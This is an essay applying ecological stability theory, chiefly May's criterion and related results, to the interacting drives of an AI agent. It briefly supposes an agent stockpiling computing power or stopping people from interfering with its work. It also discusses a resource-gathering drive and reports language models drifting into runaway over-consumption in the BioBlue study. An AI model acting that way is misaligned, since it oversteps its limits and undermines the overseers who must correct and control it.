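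An eigenvalue's distance from zero is the factor by which B stretches the corresponding pattern. Applying B repeatedly makes the pattern that stretches most dominate, so no eigenvalue should lie much further from zero than σ√(nC). This is only a sketch, because it treats B as freshly drawn at each step when the matrix actually stays the same. The full result, the *circular law*, is that when n is large, the eigenvalues of B spread evenly over a disc in the complex plane, centred at zero, with radius σ√(nC).

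Shifting the disc by the self-limitation puts its centre at −d and its rightmost point at −d + σ√(nC). The system is stable while the whole disc stays to the left of zero. So a large random system is almost surely stable if

σ√(nC) < d

and almost surely unstable if σ√(nC) > d. This is *May's criterion*. Ecologists sometimes call the left-hand side the system's complexity, as *Heterogeneity among and competition between life stages together extend the stability boundary* (2026) does. Solving for n gives the largest size that stays stable, d²/(σ²C).

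The formula also answers Gardner's question. The critical connectance is d²/(σ²n), so it halves whenever the number of variables doubles, and it never levels off. The number of links each variable can have before the system becomes unstable stays fixed. With round figures for Gardner's systems, an average self-limitation of 0.55 and a σ² of ⅓, a stable system of twenty variables could have about 17 links, which falls between his two guesses. For ten variables the formula gives a critical connectance of 9%, against roughly 15% in the simulations, so small systems seem to be somewhat more stable than a law for large ones predicts.

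### How sharp the limit is

Each entry of a random matrix is unpredictable, but a large matrix has n² of them, and their irregularities average out much as coin tosses do. Two large systems with the same n, C and σ therefore have nearly identical discs, even though their matrices have different entries. As n, C or σ increases, both discs cross zero at almost the same point, which is why stability is lost so suddenly.

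Eigenvalues near the edge of the disc fluctuate by roughly 1/√n of its radius, as Cipolloni, Erdős and colleagues explain in *On the rightmost eigenvalue of non-Hermitian random matrices* (2022). That is about a tenth of the radius for 100 drives and a hundredth for 10,000. Occasionally an eigenvalue lands much further out, and *Upper tail large deviations for extremal eigenvalues* (2026) calculates how unlikely this is when the matrix entries follow a bell curve.

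May's argument was not a rigorous proof, and mathematicians took decades to supply one. *Precise asymptotics for the spectral radius of a large random matrix* (Cipolloni, Erdős and Xu, 2022) traces the work from a first rigorous paper by Cohen and Newman in 1984 to Tao and Vu, who in 2010 proved the circular law for any distribution of entries with a finite variance. It therefore makes no difference whether the interactions follow a bell curve or take only the values +σ and −σ. May was right about where the transition occurs but wrong about its width.

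An agent with a few dozen drives is too small for a sharp limit. The simulations in *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) included 100,000 random systems of each size with a connectance of 0.5. About 98% were stable with 8 parts, 48% with 19 and 7% with 26. At this scale, each added part worsens the odds and there is no cliff. (The best formula for the position of the rightmost eigenvalue is no help here either. It contains the square root of log n − 5 log log n − log(2π⁴), which is negative until n reaches about 700 million.)

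### A limit of 32 drives

Applying the criterion to drives is an inference. Suppose that every drive in an agent pulls back towards its usual level with a strength of 1 (its self-limitation), half of all possible effects between drives are present, and a typical effect has a strength of 0.25 (σ). The largest stable size is then 1/(0.25² × 0.5), or 32 drives.

| Drives | Rightmost point of the disc | Slowest or fastest-growing pattern |
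|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.50 | halves in 1.4 units of time |
| 16 | −0.29 | halves in 2.4 |
| 24 | −0.13 | halves in 5.2 |
| 32 | 0 | neither grows nor shrinks |
| 40 | +0.12 | doubles in 5.9 |
| 64 | +0.41 | doubles in 1.7 |

A disturbance to a single isolated drive would halve in 0.7 units of time. An agent with 24 drives still recovers, but its slowest-fading disturbances last more than seven times as long. A developer who added drives one at a time could therefore detect approaching instability, because recovery would keep getting slower. Results for real matrices of this size would vary around these figures.

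Doubling the connectance, so that every drive affects every other, halves the limit to 16. Doubling σ to 0.5 instead cuts the limit to 8, because σ is squared in the formula. Making the drives respond twice as strongly to one another therefore lowers the limit as much as quadrupling the number of links. Self-limitation, d, is also squared, so doubling it raises the limit from 32 to 128.

The limit on size depends on holding the connectance C fixed, so that existing drives gain links as new ones are added. With C at 0.5, a 33rd drive affects about 16 others and is affected by about 16. If each drive instead responds to only ten others, however many there are, nC stays at 10, σ√(nC) stays at 0.79, and the agent remains within the limit at any size. Baron makes the same point about species, that stability depends on the number of interactions per species rather than the number of species, but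 adds that the formula breaks down when links become very sparse. This is probably the most useful part of May's result for judging whether adding drives is destabilising, because it implies that a new drive that hardly affects the others does little to destabilise the system.

### What the criterion assumes

May assumed that the system has an equilibrium. Baron reports the criticism that May's equations do not obviously follow from any realistic ecosystem, and gives two fuller models that lead to a similar criterion. The first is the generalised Lotka–Volterra model, a standard set of equations for interacting populations. In this model, some species may die out before the rest settle, and only the survivors then count towards the limit. By analogy, a drive that has dropped to zero would no longer count against an agent's stability, although its loss might be worse than instability. The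 second is a model of a network of neurons, built so that the resting state is an equilibrium. An AI that has trained for a long time under steady conditions plausibly has a usual balance of drives. An AI that keeps learning from users with changing demands may never settle, and the criterion does not apply without an equilibrium.

May's criterion assumes that interactions are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about any other. This is probably the assumption that an AI's drives fit least well. The drives come out of the same training and compete for the same time, so their interactions are likely to follow common patterns, as the effects in Ong and colleagues' steering experiments did. Effects may also come in matched pairs, as when two drives suppress each other, and such pairing can raise or lower the limit.

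Links may also be unevenly spread. Caution, for instance, might affect nearly every other drive, since almost anything an agent does can go wrong. Baron's version of the criterion for this case multiplies nCσ² by 1 + s², where s² is the variance in the number of links per drive divided by the square of the average. If half the drives in the example had 8 links and half had 24, s² would be 0.25. With the same relative spread at other sizes, the limit would fall from 32 drives to about 26.

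Hubs can matter much more than this. In *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem*, Patil and Meena (2026) simulated networks of 2,000 parts with an average of six links each, in which the strength of an effect depended on how well connected the two parts were. The theorem confines the eigenvalues to a set of discs, one for each part. Each disc is centred on the part's effect on itself, and its radius is the summed sizes of other parts' effects on it, ignoring sign. In these networks, the eigenvalue that determined stability fell within the disc of the most connected part. If one of an AI's drives is a hub like this, a developer would learn more from examining it than from averaging over all the drives.

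The theorem also guarantees stability without assuming random interactions. If every drive's self-limitation exceeds the total size of the other drives' effects on it, the system is stable whatever the signs of those effects. In the example of 32 drives, with strengths that follow a bell curve, the sizes of the effects on a typical drive add up to about 3.1, so the guarantee would require roughly three times the self-limitation that a random system needs.

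The premise that the interactions average zero is easier to judge. If the average is not zero, most of the eigenvalues stay in the disc, but one can fall outside it. Baron shows that for otherwise independent interactions this eigenvalue is near n times the average entry, so it moves in proportion to n while the disc grows only as √n. If the effects in the example averaged +0.1 instead of zero, this eigenvalue would cross zero at about 20 drives, before the disc did. In the pattern corresponding to this eigenvalue, all the drives rise or fall together. A negative average moves the eigenvalue in the negative direction, where it does not cause instability.

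May's criterion assumes that the effects of drives on one another average to zero. Drives that compete for an agent's time should suppress one another on average, which would violate this assumption but would not make the system less stable than the criterion predicts. It would be more dangerous if a developer trained drives to support one another, so that a surge in any of them raised the rest.

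May also held σ fixed as n grew. If σ instead shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the disc would stop expanding and there would be no limit on size. This could happen in an AI whose drives share a fixed budget of actions, because each of fifty drives has less room to crowd out the others than each of five. It would not happen if every new drive could veto the actions that the others favor. No one has measured which case is more common.

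An AI's drives almost certainly don't all limit themselves equally. Curiosity about a question fades once it is answered, whereas caution after a serious mistake might last for months. Some drives may barely limit themselves. A single value of d can represent the typical drive, but not these weakly limited ones, which are the most likely to grow out of control.

Finally, the interactions must stay constant while the system recovers. A model with fixed weights may nearly meet this condition during a single task. In an agent that keeps learning, updates that change a drive's strength can also change how it responds to other drives. If those changes are slow compared with recovery, the criterion still describes the agent at each moment. But recovery slows near the limit, so the condition fails there, where it matters most. *Will a time-varying complex system be stable?* (2026) examines this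 case.

### A reanalysis with Lyapunov functions

Several of these premises are doubtful even for ecosystems, so ecologists have spent fifty years arguing about how much May's result proves. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) reuses May's title for a reanalysis without random matrices. It relies on an idea that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. A *Lyapunov function* is a single number that measures how far a system is from equilibrium and always falls over time. If such a function exists, the system must return to equilibrium, and there is no need to compute eigenvalues. Since 1994, computers have been able to search for these functions efficiently, even when every part has a different self-limitation.

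The simplest candidate is the sum of the squared deviations of all the drives. Thorne finds that this sum's rate of change depends on the two effects between any pair of drives only through their average. Effects of +3 and −3 average to zero, so they have no effect on it. The system is certain to be stable if the largest eigenvalue of S, the matrix of these averages, is smaller than the weakest self-limitation of any drive.

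This test can be too strict. Suppose each unit of extra curiosity strengthens caution at a rate of 3, because exploring leads to more mistakes, and each unit of extra caution weakens curiosity at a rate of 1. Both drives have a self-limitation of 1. The two effects average +1, which is not smaller than 1, so the pair fails the test. Yet the pair is stable, because its eigenvalues are about −1 ± 1.7i, with negative real parts. Thorne's second test allows the drives to have different weights, which corrects for an imbalance that comes only from scale. If curiosity's squared deviation counts three times, the interaction terms cancel and the weighted sum of squared deviations always falls.

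Thorne's most general test allows any positive combination of squares and products of the deviations. A stronger version also guarantees a minimum speed of recovery, which is useful because one stable system can take far longer to recover than another.

The abstract presents all this as countering the broad conclusion people drew from May, and in one respect it does. May's theorem applies to systems whose interactions are random. It can't show that a particular large system is unstable, and it gives no reason to think an AI designed or trained with some care would resemble a random one. For example, a thousand drives would be stable with any amount of self-limitation, however small, if the two drives in every pair had equal and opposite effects on each other, such as +3 and −3.

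It doesn't refute the theorem, and Thorne doesn't claim that it does, writing near the end that the approach works "rather than negating the results of May". The most general test passes exactly those matrices whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so it can't show that a system is stable if the eigenvalue test finds it unstable. When the interactions are random, the simplest test is stricter than May's criterion because it requires every disturbance to shrink from the first moment. For a large random matrix, the biggest eigenvalue of S is about √2 times the radius of May's disc, so in the example above the test would stop guaranteeing stability at about 16 drives instead of 32. Between 16 and 32 drives, the agent still returns to its old balance, but some disturbances grow before they fade.

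The reanalysis narrows May's conclusion. Large size is a danger for systems without helpful structure, and Thorne identifies some of the structures that help. The paper doesn't measure how often real ecosystems have these structures, or settle how the speed of recovery changes with size. Its tests also need every entry of the interaction matrix, whereas May's criterion needs only a few averages. A developer with the whole matrix could compute the eigenvalues instead, but the Lyapunov tests would add a way to find which pairs of drives reinforce each other too strongly, and which drive has too little self-limitation to absorb that reinforcement.

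## Drives that limit themselves

Of the four quantities in May's criterion, self-limitation is probably the easiest for a developer to choose directly. The interactions between drives mostly emerge in training, but whether a drive weakens once its goal is met depends a good deal on how the developer wrote the goal.

Hunger is a *satiable* drive because eating brings the body closer to a set point, which weakens the hunger. The paperclip maximiser's drive is *unbounded* because one more paperclip is always worth having and success never weakens the drive. Many goals fall between the two and have *diminishing returns*, meaning more is always better, but each addition adds less value.

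If an agent's drives all follow the gradient of one utility function U, these differences appear directly in the interaction matrix. The self-limitation of a drive with strength x is then −∂²U/∂x², the rate at which the slope of U falls as the drive strengthens.

| Drive's contribution to U | Self-limitation at x = 1 | Self-limitation at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| set point at 5: −½(x − 5)² | 1 | 1 |
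| diminishing returns: ln x | 1 | 0.01 |
| unbounded: x | 0 | 0 |

Diminishing returns restrain a drive at low strengths, but the restraint fades as the drive grows. At a strength of 10, it is 99% weaker.

### When one of two drives stops limiting itself

Suppose that curiosity and caution suppress each other with a strength of 0.5 and each has a self-limitation of 1. The eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so the pair is stable. Now a developer rewrites curiosity's goal so that it no longer has a set point, and its self-limitation drops to zero:

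| Effect on | of curiosity | of caution |
|---|---|---|
| curiosity | 0 | −0.5 |
| caution | −0.5 | −1 |

The eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − 0.25 = 0, which gives +0.21 and −1.21. A small rise in curiosity now doubles about every 3.3 units of time, and caution falls by 0.41 for each unit that curiosity gains.

Weakening the suppression does not fix this. When one of two drives has no self-limitation, the product of the eigenvalues is minus the product of the drives' effects on each other. If those effects have the same sign, one eigenvalue must be positive, however weak the effects are. With a suppression of 0.1, a disturbance would take 70 units of time to double, so a developer could easily miss the problem in a short test.

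Changing one sign does fix it. If exploring leads to mistakes, curiosity might strengthen caution by 0.5 while caution still weakens curiosity by 0.5. Both eigenvalues are then −0.5. Curiosity still doesn't limit itself, but caution limits it. If caution stopped limiting itself too, the eigenvalues would be ±0.5i and the two drives would swing up and down forever. A stable system of any size needs at least one drive that limits itself, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries. If those entries are all zero, the eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts.

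### A guarantee for any number of drives

A system with any number of drives is stable if each drive's self-limitation, dᵢ, exceeds Rᵢ, the summed size of the other drives' effects on it. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue λ then lies in one of the discs |λ + dᵢ| ≤ Rᵢ, which are all to the left of zero.

This is because the largest deviation in the system always shrinks. When one drive is furthest from its usual level, the others can together push it away by at most Rᵢ times its own deviation, since none of them has moved further. It pulls itself back by dᵢ times that deviation, which is more. The argument holds even if the interactions change, as long as every drive's self-limitation exceeds the effects on it by some fixed margin. It could therefore cover an agent whose interactions change as it learns, which May's criterion handles badly.

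Each new drive reduces the margin, though. If curiosity has a self-limitation of 1 and the existing effects on it have sizes of 0.3 and 0.4, it passes the test because the effects sum to 0.7, which is less than 1. Adding thrift with an effect of 0.4 raises the sum to 1.1, so the test no longer guarantees stability, but the agent may still be stable.

The test is conservative because it adds up the effects on a drive as if they all pushed the same way at once. In the earlier example of random interactions, the sum for an average drive reaches the self-limitation of 1 at about 11 drives, while May's criterion allows 32. Doubling the self-limitation raises these figures to about 21 and 128, so the gap between the two limits widens as systems grow.

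Patil and Meena compared the edge of the rightmost disc with the true rightmost eigenvalue in a few representative networks. In the three stable networks, the eigenvalues were −0.60, −0.20 and −0.26, and the discs reached −0.24, −0.07 and −0.03. All three passed the disc test, though the last disc guaranteed only about a ninth of the actual recovery rate. In one unstable network, the eigenvalue was about 8, while the disc reached 132. These examples don't show how often a stable network fails the test.

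Patil and Meena also tried a shortcut that examines only the most connected part, and it misclassified about 6% of more than 80,000 simulated cases per network type. Such a shortcut may be useful for screening, but the guarantee requires checking every drive.

### How many species limit themselves

Most real systems probably fall between these extremes, with some parts that limit themselves strongly and others that barely do. Ecologists have long disagreed about which species limit themselves strongly. Some thought that only plants and perhaps top predators appreciably limit their own numbers, for instance by fighting over territory, while food shortages and predators limit all other species.

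Barabás, Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *Self-regulation and the stability of large ecological networks*, tested how many species in a food web must limit themselves for the web to be stable. They used seven simplified webs of 39 to 51 species and twelve detailed ones of 170 to 484. They removed all self-limitation, then restored it to a growing share of the species, picking those species at random 1,000 times for each share. The simplified webs had a realistic chance of stability only when at least half of their species limited themselves, and the detailed webs only when more than 90% did.

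Choosing the self-limiting species carefully instead of at random lowered the share needed for stability to about 20–30% in the simplified webs, but only to about 80% in the detailed ones. Plants and top predators were no more likely than other species to be in the best set, and self-limitation in those two groups alone did not stabilise any of the large webs.

More surprisingly, very strong self-limitation in some species could make a web unstable if others had none. The same can happen in the pair of drives. Suppose that success now slightly strengthens curiosity, giving it a diagonal entry of +0.05, while curiosity still raises caution by 0.5 and caution still lowers curiosity by 0.5. The pair is stable if caution has a self-limitation of 1 but unstable if it has 10, because caution then returns to normal before it has lowered curiosity much. The threshold is 5. A developer who made caution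 settle very quickly, hoping for a calmer agent, could remove the only check on curiosity.

The result seems to hold outside food webs too. Barabás and colleagues showed that in large random networks, even a few species without self-limitation are enough to cause instability, unless the effects that the two species in each pair have on each other are nearly equal and opposite. In *How species interact in species-rich communities*, one of the researchers recalls looking for exceptions and finding them only under "patently unrealistic" assumptions, such as every species feeding on a single plant.

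For an AI, the theory matters more than the figure of 90%, because the figure depends on who eats whom. If the theory applies to AI, giving most drives a set point would not be enough to stabilise an agent with hundreds of interacting drives, because a few unbounded ones could destabilise the rest. But the study calculated how much self-limitation stability would require, without measuring how much occurs in nature. Barabás and colleagues accept that real ecosystems may not be locally stable. They also consider their theory of little relevance to networks in which every part naturally limits itself, and a developer could deliberately build an agent that way.

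The limit on a drive can also come from outside it. A species that quickly uses up its food behaves, on a longer timescale, as though it limited itself. An assistant's curiosity might behave the same way if the assistant soon ran out of interesting sources.

A drive that takes several forms could gain from another effect, which *Heterogeneity among and competition between life stages together extend the stability boundary* describes for animals. Tadpoles and frogs, for example, face different predators. In the model, each species has two life stages, and the similarity of other species' effects on them is a correlation ρ, which is 1 if the effects are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When there are many species and individuals pass quickly from stage to stage, the system is stable if

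σ√(nC) < 2/√(1 + 3ρ)

where n is the number of species and each stage has a self-limitation of 1. With ρ at 1, this is May's criterion again. With ρ at 0, the right-hand side doubles, because pressures on the two stages partly cancel. Since n is under a square root, a limit of 32 species becomes 128, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 51.

The gain requires the two stages of a species to compete with each other as strongly as each competes with itself. When that competition was random, the model's limit returned to 32. An assistant's caution might similarly take two forms, checking results and asking the user questions. By analogy, having both would help only if a surge in either one reduced the need for both. Two unrelated habits with the same label wouldn't limit each other.

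### Rewards built from set points

A developer who wants self-limiting drives needs a reward that produces them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose one based on how animals regulate temperature, blood sugar and other needs. In its simplest form, the theory measures how far an animal is from its ideal state as an ordinary distance:

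D = √((h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + …)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first need and h₁* is its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. (Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive", so in their usage one number covers all the needs together. Their general formula has adjustable exponents, which can make the same meal more rewarding to a hungrier animal.)

Suppose the research assistant should read 10 sources and run 6 checks for each report. It has read 6 and run 3, so it is short by 4 sources and 3 checks, and D = √(4² + 3²) = 5.

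| Next step | D afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| read 2 more sources | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| run 2 more checks | 4.12 | 0.88 |
| read 8 more sources | 5.00 | 0 |
| read 12 more sources | 8.54 | −3.54 |

Reading gains more reward than checking at first because the assistant is further from its reading target. Reading 8 more sources puts the assistant as far above the target as it was below, so it gains no reward. Reading 12 more loses more reward than the best step gains. An agent rewarded for each source would have preferred the last row.

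Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its needs as close as possible to their set points over time, provided that it *discounts* the future, meaning that it counts later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ below 1, the total reward over a series of steps works out as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting distance D₀ is fixed, so the agent can increase the total only by making the later distances smaller. If γ is 1, the second term vanishes and only the starting and final distances matter. An agent that goes straight from a distance of 5 to zero then earns 5, and so does one that first moves out to 20 for two steps. With γ at 0.9, the direct route still earns 5, but the detour earns only 1.2. With γ at 0.999, the detour earns 4.96, so an agent trained to give the distant future heavy weight would have only a weak incentive to avoid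 it.

The theory also explains why animals correct for a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment, animals received a signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to warm up in advance, and the drop disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. A set point therefore doesn't guarantee a steady level if the agent's forecast is wrong.

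In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) extended the method to an agent whose needs change continuously, even while it rests. The agent learned to regulate itself while moving around a square containing two resources, with set points of 1 and 2, and coping with tiredness. Both versions give the agent a single objective, though developers can also train a separate learner for each need.

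### Language models with two targets

A developer can also just tell a language model that its goals have set points. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether this works over long runs, using two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model did ten 100-step runs in each of several simple environments.

In one environment, each model had to keep a single level near a target. At every step the level shifted randomly by a few units, and the model chose how much to consume, which raised the level. Both models mostly succeeded. Pihlakas and Kuriakose then gave the models two levels to regulate, each with a target of 100. The levels were independent, so keeping one near its target didn't make the other harder to control.

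Even so, both models systematically let one level run far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about 10 of their targets for most of the first 41 steps. It then began adding to the second level when that level was already too high, and the level finished about 227 above its target. In the worst example, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and eventually 325 at a time. The second level ended nearly 11,000 above its target of 100, while the first stayed within about 10 of its target.

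Another environment had two goals with diminishing returns, so balancing them was better than favoring one. Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a nearly even split but gave everything to the first goal from step 11. The totals finished at 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to keep the goals balanced improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

This is some of the most direct evidence about adding goals to a real model, and the second goal made control worse. Since the levels didn't affect each other in the environment, the interference must have come from how the models handled two targets at once. The result also shows that giving a model a set point in its instructions doesn't guarantee that it will limit itself. The models seemed to understand the task and performed it well before they drifted.

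Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble runaway optimisers, but don't claim to know the mechanism. One of their hypotheses is that a model starts to imitate its own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The worst run fits this better than a hidden urge to maximise, since a maximiser would have little reason to climb in steps of 5. In the interaction matrix, imitation would give a drive a positive effect on itself, which is the opposite of self-limitation.

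The paper's tables show selected failures, but the paper gives no overall failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common the worst cases were. The far more capable models released since may not fail this way, though their longer tasks would give any drift more time to build up.

### Making ever surer

Even a drive that works as intended might not stop at its set point. Suppose an assistant must run exactly ten checks and is 99% sure that it has. It could recount them to be surer. If each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, its confidence rises to 99.9%, then 99.99%, but never reaches 100%, so a bounded goal can lead to unbounded effort to confirm it. A more capable agent might do something worse than recount, such as stockpile computing power or stop people from interfering with its work.

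This objection also applies to homeostatic rewards. Laurencon and colleagues' agent minimises the deviation it expects over the rest of its life, and it could nearly always do more to prevent a future shortage. The animals that warmed themselves in advance were doing a harmless version of this.

One reply is to penalize effort. If the assistant would lose 100 units by falling short, a 1% doubt is an expected loss of 1. The first recount saves 0.9, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.05, the assistant stops after two. Raising the stakes to a million units adds only four more recounts, so even a small penalty limits effort when the stakes are high. But the designer has to set a penalty for every kind of effort. An agent that found an unpenalized source of computing power would have no reason to stop using it.

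Another reply is to stop trying to maximise satisfaction. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that a biological drive is more like a minimum to meet than a quantity to increase, and cites the economist Herbert Simon's view that organisms "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough. An assistant that needed to be only 99% sure of its count would gain nothing from counting again once it was that sure.

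A threshold removes the incentive to go further but doesn't forbid it. A modest plan and a drastic one can both exceed a 99% threshold, which gives the agent no reason to prefer the modest one. A drive such as thrift could lead the agent to choose the plan that uses fewer resources, as long as its other drives didn't weaken that drive too much.

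## The sign and strength of the interactions

May's criterion assumes random interactions, but the interactions among an AI's drives are probably more patterned. Some drives compete, some reinforce each other, and some activate other drives that restrain them. In one calculation, pairing the same set of effects differently raised the size of the largest stable system from 14 parts to 302.

### Two drives

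Suppose curiosity and caution each have a self-limitation of 1, caution affects curiosity with strength a, and curiosity affects caution with strength b. The eigenvalues solve (λ + 1)² = ab, so they are

λ = −1 ± √(ab)

Only the product of the two effects, ab, matters. If the effects have opposite signs, ab is negative and its square root is imaginary, so the real part is −1 however strong the effects are. The pair always returns to balance, though it oscillates as it does. With effects of +3 and −3, each oscillation takes about two units of time and is about an eighth the size of the one before.

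If the effects have the same sign, the pair becomes unstable once ab exceeds 1. This holds whether the drives suppress or support each other, because two minus signs cancel. As an unstable pair leaves its balance, drives that suppress each other move in opposite directions, while drives that support each other rise or fall together.

A rise in curiosity changes caution, which in turn changes curiosity. This feedback equals the original rise multiplied by the effect of curiosity on caution and the effect of caution on curiosity. It counteracts the rise if the product is negative and adds to it if the product is positive.

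### From two drives to many

With more drives, there are many such loops, some of which pass through three or more drives. The outcome is easiest to see when all the interactions follow one simple rule. In this table, every drive has a self-limitation of 1 and affects every other drive.

| How the drives affect one another | Fastest growth rate (negative if stable) | Largest stable number |
|---|---|---|
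| at random, with mean 0 and σ = 0.25 | −1 + 0.25√n | about 16 |
| all support each other, +0.25 | −1 + 0.25(n − 1) | 4, with 5 on the edge |
| all suppress each other, −0.25 | −0.75 | no limit |
| all suppress each other, −1.5 | +0.5 | unstable from 2 |
| equal and opposite in every pair | −1 | no limit |

The first row is May's criterion with every link present.

If mutually supporting drives are all above their usual levels by the same amount x, each pulls itself back at a rate of x, and the other n − 1 push it up at a total rate of 0.25(n − 1)x. This shared deviation shrinks with four drives, stays constant with five, and grows with six. Deviations that sum to zero shrink with any number of drives. If one drive is up by x, the others are down by x in total, so they help bring it back down.

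With mutual suppression, a common rise instead fades faster as drives are added. When the deviations cancel out, a drive that is up by x faces others that are down by x in total. Their weaker suppression pushes it up by 0.25x, but its self-limitation pulls it down by x, so the deviation fades however many drives there are.

If suppression is stronger than self-limitation, the relief is larger than the pull, and the balance fails however many drives there are. Predicting where the agent ends up requires equations that cover large changes. In the standard equations for competition, the growth rate of a drive of strength s, relative to its size, is 1 − s − c × (the sum of the other drives' strengths), where c is the strength of suppression. The rates for two drives i and j therefore differ by (c − 1)(sᵢ − sⱼ). The stronger of any two drives keeps increasing its lead until only one drive is left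 if c is above 1, while the weaker one catches up if c is below 1.

Equal and opposite effects between drives cancel in the sum of squared deviations, as in Thorne's analysis. Only self-limitation remains, so the overall size of any disturbance shrinks as e^(−t).

### Predators, competitors and partners

Real interactions vary in strength even when they follow a rule. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) extended May's result to specific types of interaction between species. Two species interact with probability C, called the connectance, and the strengths are random, but the type of interaction determines the signs. Their example uses a connectance of 0.1, strengths from a normal distribution with σ = 0.5, and a self-limitation of 1. They also ran simulations with these values, using 1,000 matrices to find the largest size at which at least half were stable.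 The agent examples are added here by analogy.

| Type of pair | Possible example in an agent | Instability begins at (theory) | Largest size mostly stable (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| predator and prey (+ −) | exploring causes mistakes that raise caution, and caution reduces exploring | 303 | 314 |
| random | no pattern | 41 | 50 |
| competition (− −) | curiosity and helpfulness take time from each other | 16 | 17 |
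| half competition, half mutualism | some pairs compete and others feed each other | 15 | 17 |
| mutualism (+ +) | helpful answers win praise, and a taste for praise leads to more helpful answers | 16 | 16 |

A drive that activates its own inhibitor is therefore far safer to add than one that competes with other drives or reinforces them. The random, predator–prey and half-and-half systems contain the same individual effects and differ only in how these are paired, so the size of the effects does not explain the difference in stability.

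The product of the two effects in a pair is again what counts, but now on average. For strengths from a bell curve, the average product is −(2/π)σ² in predator–prey pairs, zero in random ones and +(2/π)σ² in the half-and-half mixture. Dividing by σ² gives the correlation τ between the two effects, which is −0.64, 0 or +0.64. The eigenvalues no longer fill a disc. They fill an ellipse whose horizontal radius is (1 + τ) times that of May's disc and whose vertical radius is (1 − τ) times it. The system is stable if

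σ√(nC) × (1 + τ) < d

For predator–prey pairs, 1 + τ is 0.36, so √(nC) can reach about 5.5 before the system becomes unstable. For the mixture, 1 + τ is 1.64 and √(nC) can reach only about 1.2.

In a 2011 preprint of the paper, Allesina and Tang explain the shape of the ellipse through the variance of the eigenvalues. Without self-limitation, the squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the products bᵢⱼbⱼᵢ. The square of a complex eigenvalue x + iy has real part x² − y². If the products are mostly negative, the imaginary parts must be larger than the real parts, so the ellipse is tall and narrow. The drives then oscillate more but are less likely to grow without limit.

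### Why competition looks worse here

Competition can destabilize the system when only some pairs of drives compete, even though mutual suppression of 0.25 was safe at any size in the table of simple rules. The negative average is still harmless. But when only a tenth of pairs compete, the two effects in each pair match, because they are either both negative or both absent, and matching effects widen the ellipse. Patchy competition also lets drives reinforce each other indirectly. If curiosity and thrift both suppress helpfulness but don't affect each other, a rise in curiosity weakens helpfulness, which strengthens thrift, which weakens helpfulness further.

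With σ = 0.25 and every pair of drives competing, Allesina and Tang's formula allows 28 drives, compared with 16 for random interactions. Competition is safer than random interactions only when more than about 84% of pairs compete. This suggests that an agent whose drives all compete for the same hours could be more stable than one in which only a few pairs compete, if the strength of competition doesn't vary too much.

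The advantage of predator–prey pairs also depends on how they are arranged. When Allesina and Tang arranged the pairs according to two standard models of real food webs, the largest size at which the systems were mostly stable fell from 314 to 298 in one model and to 149 in the other. Effects are spread unevenly in a food web because plants only get eaten and top predators only eat. An agent whose caution checked every other drive without being checked by any of them would be similarly uneven, and might be less stable than one with its checks spread among many drives.

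### Drives that change in steps

All of these results assume that drives change continuously. An AI that learns from batches of experience changes in steps, so a check on a drive can respond to old information and overcorrect.

Suppose that each update moves every drive by h times its current rate of change. A pattern with eigenvalue λ is then multiplied by 1 + hλ at each update, so it fades only if |1 + hλ| < 1. The pair with effects of +3 and −3 has λ = −1 ± 3i, so it is stable in continuous time. With discrete updates, it is stable only if (1 − h)² + 9h² < 1, or h < 0.2. At h = 0.5, a disturbance grows by 58% at every update.

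Wang, Yang and Li (2025), in *Stability of complex communities*, studied large communities of species whose generations don't overlap, such as annual plants. Communities with random mixtures of interactions were the most stable, followed by predator–prey communities, and competitive and mutualistic ones were the least stable. As self-limitation increased, stability rose and then fell. Simulations based on two real communities of soil bacteria showed the same pattern. Too much self-limitation can make a drive overshoot. If a drive has a self-limitation of 2.5 and takes full steps, a deviation of 1 grows to −1.5, then 2.25.

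The stability of an AI's drives therefore depends partly on the size of its updates. A developer can rely on interactions of opposite sign to keep drives in balance when updates are small and frequent, but when updates are large, a strong check can itself cause instability.

### A drive that serves all the others

Some drives are *instrumental*, meaning that an agent pursues them because they help with its other goals. Gaining resources is the usual example. More computing time helps an assistant explore, check its work and answer users. Such a drive might act like a mutualist linked to every other species in an ecosystem, but this is an inference from ecology, and nobody is known to have measured it.

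Let the resource drive strengthen each of m other drives by a, and let each of them strengthen it by b. The others don't affect one another, and every drive has a self-limitation of 1. In the dangerous pattern, the m drives all rise together by y while the resource drive rises by x:

- dx/dt = −x + mby
- dy/dt = −y + ax

This gives λ = −1 ± √(mab), the two-drive formula with an extra factor of m. If a and b are both 0.25, the agent is stable with 15 drives around the hub, at the threshold with 16 and unstable with 17. Testing the drives in pairs would not reveal the problem, because ab is 0.0625 and a pair becomes unstable only when ab exceeds 1.

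Limiting the hub can stabilize the agent, but the limit required grows with the number of drives the hub serves. If the resource drive has its own self-limitation D, the agent is stable when D exceeds mab. D must exceed 2 to serve 32 drives and 4 to serve 64.

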